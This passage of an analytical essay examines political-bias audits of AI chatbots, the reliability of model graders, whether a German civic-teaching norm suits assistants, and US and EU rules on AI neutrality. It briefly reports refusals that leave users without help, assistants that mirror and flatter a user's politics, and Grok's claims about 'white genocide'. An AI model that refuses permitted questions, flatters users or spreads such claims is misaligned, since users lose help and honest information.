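| Country | United States | Sweden |
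| OpenAI model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest, in a version from May 2026 |
| Task | Short answers to political questions | Essays, speeches, posts and other texts |
| Scoring | Which side's arguments appear | Agreement with a proposal, then distance from eight parties |
| Result for OpenAI's model | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Mostly neutral on 72% of issues |

### How both results can be right

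Answer length may explain much of the difference between the two results. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a news digest's summary of the Post test, reports a strict limit of 30 words per answer. Bruinsma and colleagues allowed room for several hundred. A model that always gives the left's best argument first and the right's best argument second would have room for only the first in 30 words, so the Post would record a left-leaning answer. In a full essay, the same model would have room for both, and the Swedish classifier would record a balanced answer.

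Results also depend on the kind of text requested. Grok 4.3 received 77 neutral requests about introducing a third legal gender. It wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 20 wholly against and 25 that were neutral or mixed, while the rest leaned one way or were refusals. An auditor who tested only one task could have concluded that the model was in favour, against or neutral.

Length can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers also pleased American liberals more than conservatives, and Stray and colleagues gave the models minimal instructions. The country probably matters too, since a text that counts as left-wing in one country can be centrist in another. IssueBench, an earlier study by Paul Röttger and others, found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues, including Röttger, adapted its method for Sweden and found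 all six models closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable.

Some of the model versions differed between the audits, and versions change quickly. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes researchers who put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 American campaign and found that the traits models associated with candidates shifted over time. "GPT Chat Latest" is a label that OpenAI can attach to a new model, so a repeat of the Swedish audit next year might test a different model under the same name. But both audits used DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek looked strongly left-leaning in one and close to the middle in the other, so version alone can't explain the disagreement.

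In the Swedish audit, a model can score "in the middle" without writing anything balanced. The classifier recorded whether each text agreed with a proposal, and the proposals included both lowering taxes and making the rich pay more tax. A model that writes an enthusiastic essay for each ends up between the parties, although neither essay mentions the other side. DeepSeek and Grok seem to have behaved partly like this, since most of their texts were wholly supportive on 38 and 50 issues respectively. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. The requests may have encouraged agreement, because the researchers' example of a neutral request asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro.

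A cautious model's distance from each party is also hard to interpret. The audit coded each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2, from complete disagreement to complete agreement. It coded a neutral text as 0 and measured distance as the gap between the two numbers. A neutral model is therefore 1 point from a party that mildly agrees and 2 points from a party that completely agrees. Across all the issues, it will seem closest to whichever party gives the mildest answers, whatever that party stands for.

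The Post's method has its own problems. The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 30 questions. If so, a single answer changes a model's score by more than three points. The scoring also treats every question as deserving arguments from both left and right. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post's scoring counts that towards balance, though many people would call it false balance. The Decoder raises a similar objection about topics where one side conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

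So the Post's result is better evidence of which side a model puts first when an American wants a quick answer, and the Swedish result is better evidence of what a model writes when someone asks for help with a text. Researchers could test how much of the difference between the results depends on length by putting the Post's questions to one fixed version of a model with limits of 30, 150 and 600 words. If the share of left-only answers fell from 80% to 20% as the limit rose, length would explain most of the difference. If the share stayed near 80%, the model would have a serious lean that the Swedish method missed.

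### How reliable are the graders?

Three of these tests depend on one model grading another's text. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade the same answers. On even-handedness, it agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time.

These agreement percentages are inflated because most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 92% is clearly better than that, but much of it is on easy cases. Two models can also agree because they learned from much the same text and so miss the same things.

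When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, its scores differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, or in which one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude failed both kinds of pair. Training a model with the more lenient grader would teach it that an answer with no substance counts as fair.

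Models used as graders may also err in one political direction. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models classifying news articles frequently labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified far-left content only 19.2% of the time and far-right content only 2.0% of the time. A grader that mislabelled neutral text this way would report a left-wing lean in an assistant that had none.

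Model judges also have biases that have less to do with politics. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models used by German public authorities, cites studies showing that judges can be swayed by the order and length of answers and can favour their own output. Anthropic's grader marked Claude, OpenAI's marked GPT-5, and in the Swedish audit one Gemini model labelled another's texts. Anthropic's grader scored Gemini and Grok slightly above Claude, so any favouritism there was not enough to put Claude first.

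Human checks are still necessary and slow. Bruinsma and colleagues set aside 540 texts for two people to code independently, but published before the coding was complete. Until the coding is finished, nobody knows how often the classifier mistook a one-sided text for a balanced one.

Planting errors is a cheaper check. Researchers would take 400 answers that editors from both sides have accepted as balanced, and delete the strongest left-wing argument from half and the strongest right-wing argument from the other half. If the grader spotted 180 of the 200 left-wing deletions but only 140 of the 200 right-wing ones, an assistant trained with it could omit right-wing arguments more easily. The overall detection rate of 80% would not show this imbalance.

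### Refusals, long conversations and web sources

Refusals are hard to score. Because a refusal shows no slant, it may do well on a test that measures only perceived slant, which Stray and colleagues give as one reason to measure approval instead. Refusals are now rare in writing tasks, at 0.9% of the Swedish texts, with a high of 2.9% for DeepSeek, but even a few matter if they fall mostly on one side. Testers should also count empty answers separately. In the Swedish audit, DeepSeek returned 1,720 blanks, almost all after using up the length allowance. The researchers reasonably treated these as missing data, but if blanks cluster on certain topics, people asking about those topics get no help.

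Long conversations are the largest gap in the published tests. Anthropic graded one reply to one prompt, the Post used no personal history, and the Swedish researchers sent each request separately. Bastiaan Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that regular users bring their history with them, and that his team wants to study the effects of that history next. The Princeton audit has begun to study the effects of ChatGPT's memory. Testers could also extend paired prompts by writing two ten-message conversations that differ only in the user's politics, ending both with the same question about the minimum wage, and comparing the last replies.

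Web search is another source of slant, because an assistant can faithfully summarise a biased page. OpenAI left search out of its test, saying it relies on separate systems. The omission matters during an election, when voters want recent news. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, but others can easily repeat its count. By broadcasters' standards, citing these sites without identifying them as partisan is a failure of signposting. A grader that reads only the answer can't detect this failure, because it also needs to know who owns the sites.

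### Which Beutelsbach principles the tests cover

| Principle | What the published tests measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Controversy requirement | Whether both sides' arguments appear, and whether readers on each side approve | Whether the question was open in the first place |
| Prohibition on overwhelming | Opinions, loaded language and one-sided coverage in the text | Whether users can still judge for themselves afterwards |
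| Learner-interest principle | Whether opposing sides get equal help with their writing | Whether users learn what they want, who decides and how to influence it |

Researchers have tested the controversy requirement most, but mainly the half that concerns open questions. A model that presented two sides on whether vaccines cause autism could score well on most of these measures. The labelling test would catch this error, because researchers would have classified the question as open or settled before seeing the answer. To test the prohibition on overwhelming, graders can look for faults in the text, but measuring its effect on readers requires testing people before and after they read it.

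The neglect of the learner-interest principle could get worse as scores become more important, because a company that publishes an even-handedness score has a reason to focus on improving that score. However, part of the learner-interest principle is quite easy to check. Testers could ask about 200 policies and count how many answers name the body that decides, give the date of its next decision where there is one, and mention a way for the user to be heard. A grader with a list of correct facts could score these answers from their text alone, and people of any party could agree on the marks.

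## Does a teachers' standard suit assistants, and who may set it?

A developer could accept every test described so far and still ask why rules for German classrooms should apply to its product. Civic educators have begun to ask how their rules relate to AI, for instance in Inken Heldt's essay *Wenn Algorithmen mitreden* ("When algorithms join the conversation") in the anniversary issue of Bürger & Staat. Teachers owe their pupils restraint for several reasons, not all of which apply to assistants.

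### Adults who choose to ask

A pupil has to attend school and can't walk out when her teacher, who also marks her work, talks politics. Most users of an assistant are adults who can close the window or put the same question to a competitor. This weakens the case for holding assistants to the norm, because a rule that protects pupils may be patronising to adults who want an argument.

But Wehling's remark on the teacher's corrective function covers "other participants" in civic education events as well as pupils. Nobody has to attend an evening lecture on pensions, yet its organisers still owe the audience more than one side, because people came to learn and can't easily check what they hear. The minimum-wage voter also wants to learn and can't easily check what they are told.

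Users also have less choice of assistant than it seems, because one may come with a phone, a search page or software their employer has bought. If a school gives a class an assistant, the school's duties still apply to the lesson.

The main difference for adults is that they can waive the controversy requirement, which pupils can't do. An adult can reasonably ask an assistant for a one-sided speech or a fierce debating partner, so the requirement should be a default that users can lift with an explicit request. A business that builds the assistant into its website shouldn't be able to lift it without telling them.

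### One model and millions of users

Suppose 1,000 civics teachers each shift their pupils' support for a party by one percentage point, in a direction decided by a coin toss. Most of these shifts cancel out, so the average shift across all pupils is typically about 0.03 points (1/√1,000). If a single assistant shifts everyone by one point in the same direction, the average shift is one point. Real teachers don't lean at random, so their influence cancels out less, but pupils still meet many teachers over the years.

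This difference strengthens the case for the norm more than any other. An influence too weak to matter in one classroom could change the result of a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 US presidential election, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

Scale also makes faults easier to correct, because a developer can fix a slanted answer for everybody with one update, much faster than a ministry could retrain 1,000 teachers. But one update can also introduce a slant, as Grok's users found in 2025. A standard for assistants therefore needs a public record of who changed the rules and when, which the Beutelsbach Consensus never needed.

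### A profession and a product

Wehling could leave his principles vague because teachers have training, colleagues and supervisors to help interpret them. German civil servants must also raise doubts with their superiors if they think an order is unlawful. An AI company's staff have no comparable professional body or licence, and the model does roughly what they trained it to do. A standard for assistants therefore has to be more detailed and can't rely as much on the good faith of whoever applies it.

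Commercial interests also strengthen the case for a norm and weaken the case for letting a company judge its own compliance. A teacher's pay doesn't depend on whether her pupils agree with her, but a company benefits when users come back, and Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. A company might also soften its assistant's answers to please a government that buys its products.

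However, the legal basis is weaker for assistants. The state can require restraint from teachers it employs but has much less power over what a private company publishes. A norm can still apply without legal force, as the Consensus does.

### If neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues raise a different objection, that no assistant can be politically neutral in the sense of not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that the idea of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility, that the middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and that staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions of the assistant's maker are hidden. They add that training text and human graders introduce their own biases, and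 that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer because its output is partly random.

These arguments vary in strength. The point about the middle is a good objection to an assistant that recommends a small rise in the minimum wage as a compromise, but not to one that recommends nothing. The point about silence applies to refusals, but an assistant that explains the cleaners' case and the café owner's case isn't silent. Uncertainty about consequences makes an assistant's influence harder to measure, though experiments with comparison groups can still estimate it.

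The argument about values is harder to dismiss. A rule that gives both sides a fair hearing does suit people who value fair hearings better than it suits people who want to silence their opponents. The best reply is to concede this and claim only what philosophers call neutrality of justification. A rule is neutral in this sense if the reasons for it don't assume that one idea of the good life is better than another. A trade unionist and a café owner can both support a rule that requires the best version of each side's case to be presented, even though it commits them both to tolerance. Fisher and colleagues accept that this kind of neutrality may be possible. It also resembles Wehling's compromise, which left ultimate values aside. This reply justifies the rule but doesn't settle how to apply it, because somebody still has to decide which views deserve a hearing.

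In practice the disagreement is small, because Fisher and colleagues still want developers to aim for neutrality. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat it as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | What it could mean for the minimum-wage question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer. | The voter gets no help. |
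| Avoidance | It states the current rate and leaves it there. | She may take the current rate as the recommended one. |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view. | The answer gets long, and weak claims may look as good as strong ones. |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted. | The answer can still influence her. |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives the same answer whoever asks. | It ignores relevant facts about her. |
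| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors her own leaning. | It reinforces what she already believes. |
| System transparency | Its developer publishes its overall lean. | The lean remains. |
| Neutrality through diversity | It is one of many assistants with different leanings. | The assistants contradict each other, and some may be unsafe. |

They rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. None does well on all five, but uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on the user's control. Reflective neutrality is the furthest from what "neutrality" usually means, since an assistant that supports a rise when talking to a union member and opposes it when talking to a café owner is flattering both. It would fail the controversy requirement in both conversations.

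The right technique also depends on the question. Fisher and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models on questions for which they had already decided what a good answer should do. GPT-4o set out several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, where the researchers wanted them. But Claude also set out several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers about universal human rights, where they wanted a plain answer. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and a small human check found only 75% agreement. The models are also obsolete. The mistake is still worth testing for, because a developer that rewards pluralism on every political question will teach its model to treat basic rights as open to debate.

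### Many assistants with declared leanings

The main alternative to a common standard is a market in which socialist, conservative and liberal assistants state their leanings and users choose between them. Fisher and colleagues connect this idea to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 argument that the best test of an idea is whether it wins acceptance in open competition. Newspapers have long worked this way. No authority would have to define balance, and users who knew an assistant's politics could take them into account. If the assistants really differed, their influences would also partly cancel out, as they do with the 1,000 teachers.

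However, a declared leaning may be wrong, as the Washington Post's results for Gab's supposedly conservative Arya suggest. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose a "political nutrition label". The label would report a model's lean separately on dimensions such as economic and social questions, and describe the model's training data and the people who graded its answers. Each country would need its own label. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what goes on it.

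Their formal definition of diversity is also too easy to meet. It requires only that the variance of the answers across assistants exceeds some threshold, which can happen even when nearly everyone hears the same view. Suppose five assistants have leanings of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, from left to right. Their variance is 2. But if 90% of people use the assistant at −1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other four, the variance of what people hear is about 0.36.

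People may also choose an assistant for its price or its coding skills, or because it came with their phone. If they choose by politics, many will pick one that agrees with them and get less practice with opposing arguments than a newspaper reader gets from family and colleagues. A first-time voter who hasn't formed a view has little basis for choosing.

The two approaches can coexist. An assistant with a declared leaning is like an opinion programme, which does little harm if it is accurately labelled. Assistants that present themselves as suitable for everyone could follow the stricter norm by default and let users switch on a labelled perspective. This would give partisans what they want without imposing a partisan adviser on voters who never asked for one.

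### What would correspond to Beutelsbach?

The Consensus gained its authority because educators from rival political camps came to find the same text useful. Nothing quite like this has happened for assistants. Companies have written their own rules, and the Swiss developers of Apertus asked residents to endorse an existing charter.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a voluntary code of conduct modelled on those of journalists and scientists. They acknowledge its limits, since developers' incentives may not match the public interest and a few large companies hold most of the power. A code agreed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would also differ from the Consensus because it would be made by companies that compete for customers rather than by people who disagree about politics. Agreement at Beutelsbach was impressive because each political camp had reason to fear the other's version.

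A closer equivalent would bring together people from the left and the right who distrust each other, along with teachers, journalists and ordinary users. It would also need engineers to say which rules a model can learn. So far, governments have acted faster than any such group.

### The American order

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

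- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

*Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (Associated Press, in The Star, 2025) called the order the first explicit US government attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI. The order applies to AI the government buys, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

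Much of the order resembles the norms in earlier sections. Its truth-seeking principle is close to the epistemic test for what is controversial. Its neutrality principle says developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily see them. An openly partisan assistant could therefore comply, so the order is partly a disclosure rule. But it doesn't cover a lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text, which is probably more common than a deliberate one.

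The order also fails the paired-prompt test because the only dogma it names is associated with the left. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. American scholars and politicians disagree about whether systemic racism explains differences in income or imprisonment, so under the controversy requirement an assistant would have to present the case for that explanation as well as the case against it. Trump was blunter at the signing, where he rejected "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A future president could keep the rest of the order's wording and name a dogma of the right instead.

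### What vendors have to show

On 11 December 2025, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The guidance restates both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

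Every vendor of a language model must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary card describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. For example, it can request the hidden instructions that tell the model how to handle disputed information, or the results of bias tests such as paired prompts. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with other countries' laws. Agencies should generally avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

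The minimum package doesn't have to include a test of political slant. A vendor could assemble it from documents that most developers already publish, and the agency would still know little about how the model answers a question on the minimum wage. That may be enough for software that summarises security incidents, but it is too little for a public-facing assistant, for which Vought says agencies may want more.

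Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading developers already had contracts. Users' complaints may go to the vendor, which decides whether to act. Hickok runs a group that joined others in warning OMB that buying Grok violated the order's standard. They cited Grok's claims about "white genocide" and its apparent doubts about the Holocaust's death toll. As of March 2026 the administration had not acted on the warning and was still expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people.

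Hickok advocates stricter rules, but this complaint is serious even for someone who likes the order. A neutrality rule becomes a political weapon when an administration enforces it only against companies it dislikes, as Fairness Doctrine complaints did.

### How agencies applied the principles in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. Its June draft received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a coalition of contractors said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", because many resell or build on models that other companies trained. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for another company's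 model.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. This puts Fisher and colleagues' conclusion into legal terms, since it requires an honest attempt at a standard nobody can guarantee.

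The government formally gave up some of its demands but kept a lot of discretion. It may run its own automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause also overrides conflicting terms of service. Because the government chooses the tests, a vendor can't know in advance what its model has to pass, so its safest course may be to avoid anything that could annoy the officials in charge.

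The Pentagon kept more of the original language. In a 20 October memo, it told its buyers that complying with the White House directives was mandatory and gave them contract templates. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that each part of the department may adapt the templates to the risk of a purchase. So a company selling one model to both agencies may face different wording, and neither agency has to specify which paired prompts the model should pass or by what margin.

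### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment prevents the US government from suppressing speech because of its viewpoint, but the government has wide freedom over what it buys. Hughes (2025), in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, describes the resulting tension, in which the government can send a message through its spending even though it can't ban types of speech. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), treats whether the order is lawful and whether its principles are good as separate questions.

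Mark Lemley of Stanford, quoted in TechCrunch's *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order*, thinks the order is "clearly intended as viewpoint discrimination". Senator Edward Markey wrote a letter urging companies to fight the order, as reported in *Trump’s order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*.

Much depends on whether the condition affects what a company does outside the contract. In a 2013 case about funding to fight HIV, the Supreme Court held that the government could control how organisations spent its money but couldn't make them adopt its view of prostitution. By analogy, an agency could probably require special instructions for the version its staff use, just as it can tell a contractor what to put in a government leaflet. Requiring a company to retrain the model it sells to everybody would be harder to defend. The executive order covers how vendors develop their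 models, and GSA's clause covers how they train them, so both could affect what the public gets. Courts also haven't settled whether an assistant's answers count as its developer's speech. Fisher and colleagues point to the Supreme Court's 2024 *NetChoice* ruling, which treated platforms' content moderation choices as protected expression.

These objections are about government power, and they don't apply to a norm that companies adopt voluntarily. But if a company changes its model to avoid losing federal contracts, its adoption isn't voluntary and doesn't show that it agrees with the norm.

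### What European law covers

No general rule in EU or German law requires an assistant to be politically balanced. Several laws cover parts of the problem.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This is the nearest legal equivalent of the prohibition on overwhelming, but the requirement of significant harm makes it much narrower. The harm from an answer that leaves out the café owner's costs would fall far below that threshold.

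The Act also classifies systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence how people vote. A general assistant usually falls outside this category because its developer can say it has no such purpose. A dedicated voting adviser is a harder case, since it exists to help people choose a party. High-risk systems must meet requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year.

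An EU code of practice from July 2025 lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable general models should assess. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code is about large-scale manipulation rather than everyday slant.

The Digital Services Act could matter more for ordinary political answers. Very large platforms and search engines must assess risks to elections and public debate, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission must designate a platform or search engine as very large once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. The law requires companies to manage these risks but not to present both sides of a dispute, so a developer could comply by publishing its political tests and correcting the faults they reveal.

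Germany's Interstate Media Treaty reserves its strictest balance duties for broadcasters, and an assistant that writes individual answers on request isn't a broadcaster. The treaty also bars "media intermediaries", such as search engines, from unfairly disadvantaging particular journalistic sources. But it defines these intermediaries as services that present other people's journalism without combining it into a single offering. A chatbot that merges five articles into one paragraph arguably does combine them, so the rule may not cover the feature that makes assistants influential. Even where the rule applies, it protects publishers from unfair treatment and does little for a reader who gets only part of an argument.

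The American and European approaches may also conflict. A US agency can ask a vendor to disclose changes made to comply with foreign regulation, so a developer that changes its assistant to reduce election risks under EU law may have to explain those changes to US officials who suspect censorship. A single worldwide specification would have to satisfy both the US and the EU. Separate versions would be easier to defend politically but harder to test.

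### Citizens and auditors

If neither companies nor governments are well suited to write the standard, the public could write some of it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers favoured statements with support in both. The resulting rules emphasised objectivity and impartiality more than Anthropic's own. Yet a model trained on them showed much the same political leanings as one trained on Anthropic's rules.

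That result suggests public participation may do more for a norm's legitimacy than for a model's behaviour, at least while the rules stay general. A panel would add more by deciding difficult cases. For example, it could compare two answers about rent controls and explain which is fairer, or decide how an assistant should describe a party that wants to limit asylum. Its members would need time to hear from experts and opponents, which an online vote doesn't give them. The panel could require support from, say, 60% of the members on each side before adopting a ruling, so that a temporary majority couldn't impose its own version.

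Such a panel would also have weaknesses. Its organisers choose the questions and the experts, and a panel of Americans has no authority to decide how an assistant should discuss Danish wages. Panel members might also agree on a common mistake, so factual questions would still need evidence from outside the panel.

It would be better for a panel to choose the standard and for auditors from more than one organisation to check compliance, because an auditor who also sets the pass mark is making the political decision. Hickok wants independent evaluation because a vendor that benefits from a good score shouldn't produce it. An auditor could test the assistant in each country where people use it, with unpublished paired prompts that a developer can't train for. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer picks and pays it, so auditors could be assigned by lot and paid from a common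 fund.

On some issues, a panel with members from every political camp will not agree. The developer would still need a rule for these issues, because users will keep asking about them. It could publish its own choice alongside the alternatives and a record of which members objected and why. This choice would have less authority than a consensus, but people could see that the panel had not agreed on it.
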